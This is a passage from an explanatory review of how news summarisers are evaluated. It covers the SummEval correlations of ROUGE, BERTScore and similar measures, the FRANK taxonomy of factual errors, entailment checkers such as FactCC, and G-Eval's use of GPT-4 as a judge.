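| ROUGE-L | References | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | References | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| METEOR | References | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| chrF | References | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore precision | References | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore recall | References | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
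| BERTScore F1 | References | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| MoverScore | References | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Density of copying | Source | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Share of new word pairs | Source | 0.03 | −0.54 | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Length | Neither | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The paper counts 16 systems, but its table of expert ratings has 17 rows, two of them for versions of one system, Pegasus. The correlations also fit 17 systems, because the values for coherence, consistency and relevance are whole numbers divided by 136, the number of pairs that 17 systems make. They can therefore be converted into counts of pairs that a metric ordered as the experts did. On consistency, ROUGE-3 matched the experts' order on 116 of the 136 pairs and BERTScore F1 on 71, just over half.

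BERTScore's recall did well on consistency, but its precision did worse than chance, probably because of summary length. Extractive systems wrote the longest and most faithful summaries in the study. LEAD-3, for example, averaged 87 words, while BART, one of the best abstractive systems, averaged 62. Recall favours long summaries, so it gave the extractive systems higher scores, while precision gave them lower ones. F1's correlation with consistency ended up close to zero.

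On relevance, ROUGE-1 and BERTScore F1 differed by only one in the number of system pairs they ranked in the same order as the experts. chrF scored best. It counts shared runs of characters instead of words, so it gives partial credit when a word has a different ending. The share of word pairs that a summary repeats, which can be measured without a reference, was nearly as informative, with a correlation of −0.46 with relevance. The references were themselves a weak standard. The experts rated their relevance at 3.77, below ten of the 17 systems, and LEAD-3 got 4.14.

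Coherence was the hardest quality to predict, and chrF was the only similarity measure to score above 0.31 on it. Fabbri and colleagues point out that most of these measures align pieces of text with one another, which reveals little about how one sentence leads to the next.

### Copying and faithfulness

The experts gave all four extractive systems between 4.97 and 4.99 for consistency. Most abstractive systems of the time also copied heavily. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that this copying is why overlap tracked consistency so well.

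The study's own table supports this. Density measures only copying. It is the length of the copied run each word belongs to, averaged over all the words in the summary. If a ten-word summary consists of a run of seven words from the article and another of three, its density is (7 × 7 + 3 × 3) / 10 = 5.8. The density of LEAD-3's summaries was 58 and BART's was 15. Density uses no reference and no language model, yet its correlation with consistency was 0.65. Only ROUGE-3 and BERTScore recall did better in the study, the latter by one pair.

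ROUGE compares a summary with reference summaries, not with the article, so copying from the article affects the score only indirectly. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found that about 83% of the words in CNN/DailyMail references also occur in the articles. When a summary and a reference share a run of three words, both probably took it from the article, so a system that copies long runs will share more of them with the references.

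A summary can copy most of its words from the article and still be false. One article in the dataset reports that Paul Merson, a football pundit, criticised the Tottenham player Andros Townsend, who had come on with seven minutes left in a match. In the summary by Improve-abs, an abstractive system, Merson is the substitute. Apart from his name, the false sentence is a single run of 15 words from the article. Its density is 13.5, compared with 17 for a sentence of the same length copied whole. The experts' median rating for the summary's consistency was 1.

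Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, tested the copying explanation on the *SummEval* ratings. They looked at two trained entailment models, FactCC and DAE, which compare a summary with its source and were supposed to detect factual errors. Scores from FactCC had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings of individual summaries and 0.59 with density. For DAE the figures were 0.38 and 0.76. Both models were apparently measuring copying more than faithfulness. They then checked how often each score put a pair of systems in the human order for consistency:

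| Score | All pairs of systems | Pairs of abstractive, faithful systems |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| Model trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

The right-hand column covers systems with a consistency above 4.5 and a density below 30, the kind that researchers most wanted to compare. Here density and both models did worse than chance. The last row is Durmus and colleagues' own model. During training they penalised it whenever its internal representation of a summary could predict the summary's density, so it had to rely on other signs of error. Its 59% is a modest improvement.

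By the figures that Fabbri and colleagues published, only about nine systems meet both conditions for the right-hand column, and their average consistency ratings all lie between 4.65 and 4.95. Gaps that small could easily change with another hundred articles. The drop from 80% to 40% is strong evidence that the scores had relied on copying, but weak evidence that they rank good abstractive systems in reverse order.

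Copying probably explains much of the fluency column too. Sentences taken from a newspaper are usually well formed, so the systems that did well on consistency tended to do well on fluency. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, describe a direct check in which Ori Ernst and colleagues deliberately damaged summaries. They either reduced every verb to its dictionary form, which made the text ungrammatical, or replaced people's names with others from the article, which made it false. Reference-based measures that had correlated well with the experts' ratings of fluency and consistency did not detect the damage.

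### What 16 systems can establish

Every correlation in the first table rests on 17 points. Suppose a measure assigned its scores at random. Its τ would be 0 on average, with a standard deviation of

√( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) )

for n systems, which is 0.18 when n is 17. About 95% of such useless measures would therefore land between −0.35 and 0.35. ROUGE-3's 0.71 on consistency is far outside that range. On relevance, the results for ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, BLEU and MoverScore are all inside it, and on coherence only chrF's 0.40 in the table is outside. Fabbri and colleagues also tried 34 scores on each quality, so one or two would fall outside the range by luck even if none of them worked.

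A more realistic estimate has to allow for the choice of articles as well as systems. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) did this by bootstrapping. They drew 16 systems and 100 articles from the dataset with replacement, so that some appeared twice and others not at all, recomputed the correlation with the relevance ratings, and repeated this many times. The middle 95% of the results gave ROUGE-2 its wide interval of −0.09 to 0.84. They calculate that this means ROUGE-2 ranks between 9% and 54% of system pairs wrongly, though the true figure is probably not at either extreme.

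To test such intervals, they split the systems and articles in half, computed an interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. On the *SummEval* data, it did so 98% of the time when they resampled both systems and articles, but 70% of the time when they resampled only the articles. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from having so few systems, and rating more articles would do little to reduce it. On an older dataset with 58 systems, the interval for ROUGE-2 was much narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

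Sixteen systems are enough to show that a strong correlation is not an accident, but rarely enough to show that one measure beats another. In these tests, only BERTScore and QAEval were significantly better than other measures at ranking the *SummEval* systems for relevance. QAEval generates questions from the reference and checks whether the summary answers them. The size of BERTScore's advantage is also unclear. Fabbri and colleagues put its correlation with relevance at 0.43, while Deutsch and colleagues put it at 0.77 in a 2022 paper that used the same ratings. The two calculations differ in the number of systems, and probably in the references and the settings of BERTScore.

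### Systems with close scores

In their 2022 paper, Deutsch and colleagues based the figure of half a point for a typical ROUGE-1 improvement on a survey of 23 papers from 2020 and 2021. They compared the two best systems in each paper and found an average gap of 0.49 points and a largest gap of 1.28.

To test the measures at that distance, they recomputed τ using only pairs of systems whose scores were close:

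| Measure and dataset | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, *SummEval* | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-1, the dataset of Bhandari and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| BERTScore, *SummEval* | 0.77 | 0.42 |

Two systems count as close on ROUGE-1 if their scores are less than half a point apart, and on BERTScore if they are among the closest fifth of the pairs. A correlation of 0.08 is nearly useless for deciding whether a new system is better. But a fifth of the pairs in *SummEval* is only 24, so a τ of 0.08 means that the metric ranked about 13 pairs correctly and 11 incorrectly.

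The experts' ranking of systems this close is also uncertain. Deutsch and colleagues drew two random samples of articles and ranked the systems by the human ratings in each. With 100 articles per sample, the two rankings had a τ of only about 0.8 to 0.85, so some of the close pairs may have no reliable human order for ROUGE to match. They conclude that there may be too little data for a firm verdict, but that a field that relies on half-point gains should have better evidence that the gains are real. They add that ROUGE gaps of 5 to 10 points did predict the human order, so steady gains over several years probably reflected better summaries.

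### GPT-3 and the end of the large-gap rule

Large gaps in similarity scores became unreliable once summarisers no longer learned from the references. Goyal and colleagues compared three systems. BRIO, which was trained on the references, had the best published scores on CNN/DailyMail. T0 was trained on many tasks, including summarisation on several standard collections. The third system, a version of GPT-3, received only an instruction to summarise the article in a given number of sentences.

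They collected 100 new articles each from CNN and the BBC, published in 2022, so that GPT-3 could not have seen them in training. Three crowd workers per article chose the best and worst summaries according to what they would like to see when browsing the web. Workers could choose more than one, so the percentages need not add up to 100:

| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: best | BBC: worst |
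|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

The figures are majority votes. The three workers unanimously chose GPT-3 as best for fewer than 30% of the articles, so tastes varied, but the overall preference was clear.

Automatic scores gave the opposite order. On 500 older CNN articles with references, ROUGE-1 was 38.5 for BRIO, 35.1 for T0 and 31.9 for GPT-3. On XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence references, it was 49.7 for BRIO and 28.8 for GPT-3. Based on the evidence from 2020, these gaps of about 7 and 21 points between BRIO and GPT-3 should have shown clearly which system was better. BERTScore also ranked GPT-3 last on both datasets, although on CNN it was only slightly behind BRIO, at 0.858 against 0.864.

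The most likely explanation is that the scores measured how closely a summary imitated the references, which BRIO had learned to do and GPT-3 had not. The results for T0 are consistent with this. T0 had trained on three of the four collections that Goyal and colleagues used, and it got higher ROUGE scores than GPT-3 on those three and lower ones on the fourth, Newsroom.

Comparing summaries with the source article instead of the reference summaries did not solve the problem. GPT-3 generally scored low on FactCC, DAE and similar measures of factual accuracy, although Goyal and colleagues rarely found a factual error when they read its summaries. The exception was XSum, where GPT-3 scored highest on most of these measures. XSum was also the only dataset on which GPT-3 copied more from the article than its rivals did, which fits Durmus and colleagues' finding that such measures give higher scores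 to summaries that copy more.

The comparison is limited because people judged summaries of new articles, while the measures scored summaries of old ones. Goyal and colleagues needed references to compute ROUGE, and the new articles had none in the standard form. GPT-3 could in principle have done worse on the older articles, but they saw no difference in its quality there. The workers also gave preferences instead of rating the four qualities separately, so the result cannot show which quality ROUGE measured incorrectly.

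### A dataset that outlived its systems

The 2020 correlations describe systems that researchers have long since replaced, but the ratings are still in use. Researchers re-ran the similarity measures on the ratings in 2026, and in October of that year *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* used the ratings to test 17 language-model judges.

The experts' high ratings make *SummEval* awkward for testing language models as judges. Their median rating for fluency was 5 on 86% of the summaries. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that 89% of the human ratings for consistency were 5. Of the language models it compared as judges, a version of Mistral came out far ahead on consistency, even though its Pearson correlation with the human ratings was only 0.12. Mistral had given almost everything a 5, as the human raters had, while the other models did so about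 30% of the time. *ReFeR* (2024) similarly found that small models that gave uniformly high scores correlated better with people than larger models that followed the rating instructions more strictly. It concludes that *SummEval* is unsuitable for testing the paper's judging method without a sample whose ratings are evenly spread.

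## Factual errors sorted by type: the FRANK study

The summarisers in *SummEval* copied heavily, so most of their summaries were faithful. Systems that had to write a new sentence did much worse. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied 500 BBC articles from XSum, where the reference summary is the article's opening sentence and the source is the rest. Three trained annotators compared each summary with its article and marked any words that the article did not support. In 73% to 79% of the summaries by four neural systems, all three annotators marked at least one word in common.

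Researchers call unsupported content a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the article, from extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One system made an intrinsic error by describing Khan as a former mayor. Another system's summary had "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" winning the election, and "Nigel" is extrinsic because it appears nowhere in the article. That summary still scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1 against the reference, compared with 66.7 for an accurate summary.

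Extrinsic hallucinations were much more common than intrinsic ones. They can be true, so the annotators also checked them against Wikipedia and Google. Even for the best system, BERTS2S, about nine in ten of the summaries with hallucinations were false.

The references themselves contained hallucinations in 77% of cases, because journalists put facts in the opening sentence that they don't repeat later. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) describes a reference that places a cyclist's win at the European championships in Paris, though the source text mentions neither the championships nor Paris. A summariser trained on such references learns to add information that isn't in the source.

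Fluency and similarity to a reference were therefore poor signs of faithfulness, and researchers began to measure it separately. In the XSum study, the Spearman correlation with annotators' faithfulness judgments was 0.20 for ROUGE-1 and 0.19 for BERTScore, both of which compared the summary with the reference. It was 0.43 for an entailment model, which compared the summary with the source.

### Entailment models and FactCC

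An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the second follows from the first. For example, the premise "The council rejected the bridge plan on Monday" entails "The plan did not win the council's approval", contradicts "The council approved the plan" and is neutral towards "Residents had protested against the plan." The model learns from sentence pairs that people have labelled in this way, and it outputs a probability for each label. Because it processes the two texts together, it can learn that "approved" and "rejected" are incompatible when they describe the same vote. To score faithfulness, an evaluator uses the source document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and takes the probability of entailment as the score.

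Maynez and colleagues trained their entailment model on Multi-NLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, and used it to pick the best of the four systems' summaries for each article. The share of faithful summaries rose to 31.5%, from 26.9% for BERTS2S alone, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. They also point out that a system can score well by copying an article's first sentence, because the article always entails it.

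Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, wanted a classifier that would check one summary sentence against a whole article. No large collection of labelled examples existed, so they wrote a program to make one. The program took random sentences from news articles as correct claims. It made more correct claims by machine-translating sentences into another language and back, which changes the wording but usually keeps the meaning. To make incorrect claims, it swapped a name or number for another from the same article, changed a pronoun, or added or removed a "not". From the invented bridge story, for example, it might produce "Repairs will not cost £3 million." Finally, it dropped or repeated a few words at random to imitate the output of a neural summariser.

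This gave about a million examples, half of them incorrect. Kryściński and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on them to make FactCC. On 503 sentences by real summarisers, which they labelled themselves, FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on correct sentences and the accuracy on incorrect ones, so guessing gives 50%. The same BERT model scored 52% when trained on Multi-NLI instead.

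That 52% seems inconsistent with the 0.43 on XSum. One possible reason is that Kryściński and colleagues removed the neutral pairs before training. An invented detail usually doesn't contradict the article, so a model trained without the neutral label may handle it poorly. The summaries also differ, since an error in CNN/DailyMail is often one wrong name in a copied sentence, which is the kind of error FactCC was trained on.

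### Seven types of error

Researchers had tested FactCC and competing measures on different summaries, which made the results hard to compare. Pagnoni and colleagues built FRANK to provide a common test and to show which errors each measure misses. It contains 2,250 summaries, with 4,942 sentences in total, of 250 CNN/DailyMail articles summarized by five systems and 250 XSum articles summarized by four.

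Three crowd workers judged each sentence in the context of the whole summary. They first decided whether the sentence was factual and, if not, chose one or more types of error. These examples use the bridge story, in which the council voted on Monday to close the bridge to lorries from 1 June because engineers had found cracks in March.

| Group | Type | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Within one statement | Relation: the wrong action or state | The council refused to close the bridge to lorries. |
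| Within one statement | Entity: the wrong participant | Engineers voted to close the bridge to lorries. |
| Within one statement | Circumstance: the wrong time, place or manner | The bridge will close to lorries from 1 March. |
| Between statements | Coreference: a pronoun that points to the wrong thing or to nothing | Engineers found cracks in March. They voted on Monday to close the bridge to lorries. |
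| Between statements | Discourse link: the wrong order or cause | The council voted to close the bridge to lorries, and engineers then found cracks. |
| Not verifiable | Out of article: information the source lacks | Lorries will have to take the coast road instead. |
| Not verifiable | Grammar: too garbled to have a meaning | The bridge lorries voted has close in supports. |

Pagnoni and colleagues call these groups semantic frame errors, discourse errors and content verifiability errors. In linguistics, a semantic frame is a description of an event, its participants and its circumstances. About 1% of the errors did not fit any of the seven types.

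FRANK uses sentence labels because a pilot in which people rated whole summaries had produced lower agreement. Later work supports this choice. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models label each sentence of summaries that people had labelled only as a whole. They compared people's labels with the average of the sentence labels and with a strict rule, under which one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. People's labels followed the average more closely on two of the four benchmarks with all five models' sentence labels, and on the other two with three of the five models' labels. An annotator then checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had called faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful.

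FRANK's workers could not skip over a false sentence in this way. But a summary's score in the benchmark is still the mean of its sentence judgments, so one false sentence in three lowers the score by only a third. The error rates follow the strict rule instead.

Individual workers agreed only moderately on whether a sentence was factual, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement among several raters, corrected for chance) of 0.58. For sentences that all three workers judged not factual, the kappa for the type of error was 0.39.

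### How often the systems were wrong

By the majority of the workers, 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries contained at least one factual error.

| System | Collection | Summaries with an error | Commonest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | CNN/DailyMail | 75% | Entity, grammar |
| Bottom-Up | CNN/DailyMail | 63% | Entity, grammar |
| BERTSum | CNN/DailyMail | 27% | Entity, coreference |
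| Pointer-generator | CNN/DailyMail | 27% | Entity, coreference |
| BART | CNN/DailyMail | 24% | Coreference, entity |
| Pointer-generator | XSum | 97% | Out of article, entity |
| TransS2S | XSum | 97% | Out of article, entity |
| TConvS2S | XSum | 90% | Out of article, entity |
| BERTS2S | XSum | 84% | Out of article, entity |

The pointer-generator network, which can copy words from the article, performed very differently on the two datasets. On CNN/DailyMail it copied long passages and did about as well as BERTSum, a newer system that starts from a pretrained language model. On XSum, where copying a sentence doesn't produce a summary like the references, nearly everything it wrote was wrong. Pretraining helped on CNN/DailyMail mainly by reducing errors within a statement, so errors between statements make up a larger share of the errors BERTSum and BART made.

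FRANK reused XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had already annotated, and its error rates are higher. For BERTS2S, the rate is 84% in FRANK and 73% in the earlier study. FRANK required two of three workers to find an error in the sentence, whereas the earlier figure counts an error only when all three annotators marked the same word. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) merged nine collections of human judgments in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* and found 98 summaries that FRANK and the earlier study had given opposite labels. They settled those cases by reading the summaries themselves.

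### How well the measures tracked the errors

Pagnoni and colleagues report partial correlations, which they calculate after subtracting each system's averages. This step reduces the correlation to zero for FEQA, which writes questions about a summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers. FEQA's scores rise with the human scores across all 2,250 summaries, but the trend is almost flat within any one system's summaries.

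Each cell gives the partial Pearson correlation with the human scores, then the partial Spearman correlation.

| Measure | Compared with | All data | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Reference | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.14 / 0.20 |
| ROUGE-1 | Reference | 0.14 / 0.10 | 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.09 |
| ROUGE-L | Reference | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.11 / 0.09 | 0.16 / 0.10 |
| BERTScore precision | Source | 0.27 / 0.24 | 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.09 |
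| BERTScore recall | Source | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.07 / 0.03 |
| FactCC | Source | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.36 / 0.33 | 0.07 / 0.25 |
| DAE | Source | 0.16 / 0.14 | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.04 / 0.28 |
| QAGS | Source | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.13 / 0.09 | −0.02 / 0.01 |
| FEQA | Source | 0.00 / 0.01 | −0.01 / −0.01 | 0.02 / 0.07 |

DAE is an entailment model that checks each grammatical link between two words, such as that between a verb and its subject. QAGS asks and answers questions, as FEQA does. None of these measures is good. A Pearson correlation of 0.27, the highest for all the data, means that BERTScore precision accounts for about 7% of the variation in human scores once the system and the collection are out of the picture. (The paper's text gives BERTScore a Spearman correlation of 0.35, but its table has 0.24.)

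BERTScore has a higher Pearson correlation than FactCC but a lower Spearman correlation. Pearson is probably more reliable here. An XSum summary has one sentence, so FactCC scores it either 0 or 1, and the human scores also lie at the extremes. Subtracting each system's average leaves all of that system's zeros with the same remainder, but the remainder differs between systems. Ranking the remainders therefore sorts the zeros by system, which brings back the differences that the subtraction was meant to remove. This would explain why FactCC and DAE have much higher Spearman than Pearson correlations on XSum. It would also explain why a baseline that extracts facts from both texts and matches them got 0.00 on Pearson and −0.45 on Spearman.

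Subtracting averages doesn't correct for the fact that BERTScore compared summaries with the source while ROUGE compared them with the reference. That difference could by itself explain the gap between the two metrics. There is a hint of this in the earlier XSum study, where both metrics used the reference and BERTScore did no better than ROUGE-1. BERTScore's results with the source are also consistent with this explanation, since precision, which measures support, had about twice the correlation of recall, which measures coverage. A direct test would score ROUGE precision against the source on the same summaries, but FRANK doesn't include one.

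Copying may also explain some of BERTScore's lead. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) found that systems whose summaries took more of their words from the article tended to score higher on every faithfulness measure tested. But on the *SummEval* ratings, Durmus and colleagues found that the share of a summary's words that occur in the article put only 57% of system pairs in the right order for faithfulness, far fewer than the length of the copied passages did.

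### Which errors each measure caught

Pagnoni and colleagues tested which errors each measure detected by leaving out one group of errors at a time and recomputing the partial correlation. If the correlation fell, the measure had been detecting errors in that group.

Most of the correlation of ROUGE-L and BERTScore with human ratings came from content that workers couldn't verify, mainly information that wasn't in the article. Errors within a statement contributed little to BERTScore's correlation, and ROUGE-L's correlation rose when they were left out.

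This is unsurprising given how the metrics match words. In the sentence about the coast road, four of the nine words ("have", "take", "coast" and "instead") have no exact match in the bridge story. By contrast, every word of "Engineers voted on Monday to close the Harbour Road bridge to lorries" comes from the story, and the only error is who voted. BERTScore finds a close match for every token in that sentence, and ROUGE also finds most of its words if the reference covers the same facts.

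Guo and colleagues re-ran BERTScore precision on FRANK, again comparing each summary with its source, and got a more favourable result. On CNN/DailyMail, the metric did respond to errors within a statement. The two analyses may differ because Guo and colleagues changed the labels of one error type at a time instead of leaving the errors out.

FactCC was the best measure at detecting errors within a statement because it was trained on artificial errors of that kind. Some swapped names or numbers, which produces entity and circumstance errors, and others added a "not", which reverses a relation. None of them included outside information, because every substituted name or number came from the same article. XSum summaries contain a lot of outside information, and FactCC's Pearson correlation there was a fifth of its value on CNN/DailyMail.

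FactCC's correlation was close to zero on errors between statements, although its training data included swapped pronouns. A typical swap turns "his estranged wife" into "your estranged wife", which looks odd in any news story. Summarisers more often write a pronoun that fits the sentence but has nothing to refer to. FactCC processes one summary sentence at a time, so it cannot check whether the previous sentence named anyone.

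The question-based measures also did badly on errors between statements, and FRANK reports that DAE did best on them. DAE's result looks fragile. Its input was limited to 128 tokens of article and summary combined, which cut off the end of most CNN/DailyMail articles. A later version, trained on human labels, was the best of the three measures Guo and colleagues tested at detecting unverifiable content, but it was poor on the other two groups of errors. All three measures generally did worst on errors between statements. FRANK also contains few such errors, and almost none in XSum, where summaries are one sentence long.

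### Newer summaries and newer checkers

FRANK's systems date from before 2021, and their mistakes were relatively easy to detect. The entailment measures and QAGS did better on the older CNN/DailyMail systems than on BERTSum and BART. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern with more data when they sorted CNN/DailyMail summaries by the age of the system and tested nine detectors, including DAE and several that used ChatGPT. Balanced accuracy fell by about ten points on average from the oldest systems to the newest. DAE fell from 70% to 59%, and QAFactEval, a later question-based measure, from 80% to 62%. There was no consistent drop on XSum. A detector that improves its average on a mixed benchmark may therefore only be getting better at catching errors that current systems no longer make.

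Language models do better on FRANK than the measures of 2021. Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025), in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate faithfulness from 1 to 5 after seeing two rated examples. Its Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.66 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.47 on XSum. In the same test, FactCC's correlations were 0.49 and 0.07, and ROUGE-1's were 0.27 and 0.18. These figures aren't comparable with Pagnoni and colleagues' partial correlations, because Lee and colleagues don't mention removing the differences between systems. But DAE did better than Llama at sorting XSum summaries into correct and incorrect, with a balanced accuracy of 84% against Llama's 74%.

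Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on FRANK in *InFi-Check*. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 76.5% at telling summaries with errors from those without, and OpenAI's o3 had 75.5%. Naming the type of error was much harder. o3 named 54% of the relation errors and 47% of the entity errors, but only 14% of the out-of-article errors and 3% of the coreference errors. These percentages understate the models' ability, because a summary can contain several types of error and the models tend to name just one.

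Some of the disagreement probably comes from the labels. Tang and colleagues found that sentences labeled as entity errors in FRANK sometimes contain outside information, which has its own category. Pagnoni and colleagues report that coreference errors confused their workers most. When two workers found one and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all 70% of the time. A worker who has just read the article knows who "she" is and easily misses that the summary never introduced her.

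## A language model scores the same news summaries: G-Eval and its re-tests

An evaluator can also give the article and the summary to a large language model and ask for a rating. This needs no reference summary and no training on labelled errors, only a description of the quality to rate. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-4 on the expert-rated summaries in *SummEval*. GPT-4's ratings of single summaries followed the experts' far more closely than ROUGE or BERTScore did. Liu and colleagues also warned that a language model may overrate text written by a language model, and later studies have investigated this. A 2026 study helps explain why newer language models' fluency scores for the same summaries disagree so badly with the experts'.

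### From a prompt to a score

G-Eval rates one quality at a time. The prompt for coherence describes the task of rating a summary of a news article, gives a scale from 1 to 5, and defines a coherent summary as one that builds from one sentence to the next and doesn't just pile up related facts.

Liu and colleagues have the model work out how to apply the definition. They add the heading "Evaluation Steps" and let the model continue. For coherence, it wrote three steps: read the article and find its main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. These steps become part of the prompt, followed by the article, the summary and a form that ends with "Coherence:", so the model writes a number next. The coherence score partly measures relevance, because the second step checks for the main points, which a well-organised summary can still miss.

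A bare number has drawbacks. Language models usually answer in whole numbers, even when the prompt asks for decimals, and they often give most summaries the same one. G-Eval therefore weights each possible rating by its probability:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

GPT-4 did not output its probabilities, so Liu and colleagues collected 20 answers per summary and used the share of answers that gave each rating instead. The invented summary that says cars and buses may still cross the Harbour Road bridge, but leaves out the lorry ban, might get a relevance rating of 1 three times, 2 eleven times and 3 six times. Its score would be 0.15 × 1 + 0.55 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 = 2.15. Another summary might get a 2 twelve times, a 3 seven times and a 4 once, for a score of 2.45. The most common answer is 2 for both, so a single answer for each could well have left them tied.

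The extra decimals do not guarantee accuracy. In the paper's illustration, the *SummEval* summary that wrongly puts the pundit Paul Merson on the pitch received a coherence score of 2.59, while the three experts gave it 2, 1 and 1.

### Agreement with the experts on single summaries

Liu and colleagues computed summary-level correlations, which compare the summaries of the same article by different systems. These are the Spearman correlations with the experts' ratings:

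| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| BERTScore | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| UniEval | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5, full G-Eval prompt | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, scale only | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4, without generated steps | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
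| GPT-4, full G-Eval prompt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

UniEval is a smaller trained model that scores each quality by answering a question about the texts. The G-Eval paper gives GPT-4's average over the four qualities as 0.514, but the four figures it reports average 0.536, and GPT-4 ranks first with either average.

Part of the wide gap between GPT-4 and the similarity measures may exist because ROUGE and BERTScore compared each summary with a reference, while GPT-4 received the article. The similarity measures also look much weaker here than they did at ranking whole systems. ROUGE-1 had a Kendall correlation of 0.53 with the experts on consistency when Fabbri and colleagues averaged over 100 articles, but 0.13 when Liu and colleagues compared single summaries.

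GPT-4's lead over UniEval is smaller. The two are nearly level on coherence, and GPT-4 is clearly ahead only on relevance. When Liu and colleagues asked only for a score from 1 to 5 on each quality, without the rest of the prompt, GPT-4 beat UniEval on relevance alone. Adding the task description and definitions of the qualities raised its correlations by 0.04 to 0.07, and adding the generated steps raised them by only another 0.01 to 0.02. Even with the full prompt, GPT-3.5 did worse than UniEval on all four qualities.

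Weighting scores by probability raised the Spearman correlations by up to 0.04 but lowered Kendall's τ on every quality. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to ties. Whole-number scores leave many pairs of summaries tied, and the paper's calculation of τ doesn't count a tied pair as an error, so a judge that separates fewer summaries can get a higher τ.

The paper also tests consistency on a second set of human judgments, which researchers had collected to evaluate the question-based measure QAGS:

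| Measure | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| BARTScore | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| UniEval | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.69 | 0.54 |

These are again Spearman correlations. BARTScore is the average likelihood that the model BART assigns to the text. It matched GPT-4 on CNN/DailyMail, where summaries copy long passages, but failed on XSum, where they don't. GPT-4's correlation fell much less, which is good evidence that its scores did not just reflect copying. On XSum, even GPT-3.5 did far better than the similarity measures.

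### Comparing two summaries

A language model can also choose between summaries instead of rating them. It receives the article and two summaries, labelled A and B, and names the better one. The evaluator can use the probabilities of the two labels to measure how strongly the model prefers one summary. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, the evaluator rescales them to add up to 1, and the preference for A is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

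Comparing two summaries removes the problem of a judge that is too strict or too lenient, because only the difference between the summaries counts. But a comparison cannot show whether either summary is good enough to use, and comparing many systems requires many model calls. The 16 systems in *SummEval* make 120 pairs per article, and each pair needs two calls because the judge's choice often depends on which summary comes first.

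Some models' choices depend more on the order of the summaries than on their text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had three models compare pairs of news article summaries, then swapped the order of each pair. A model choosing at random would change its choice about half the time. GPT-4 changed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and a small version of Llama 2 in 89%.

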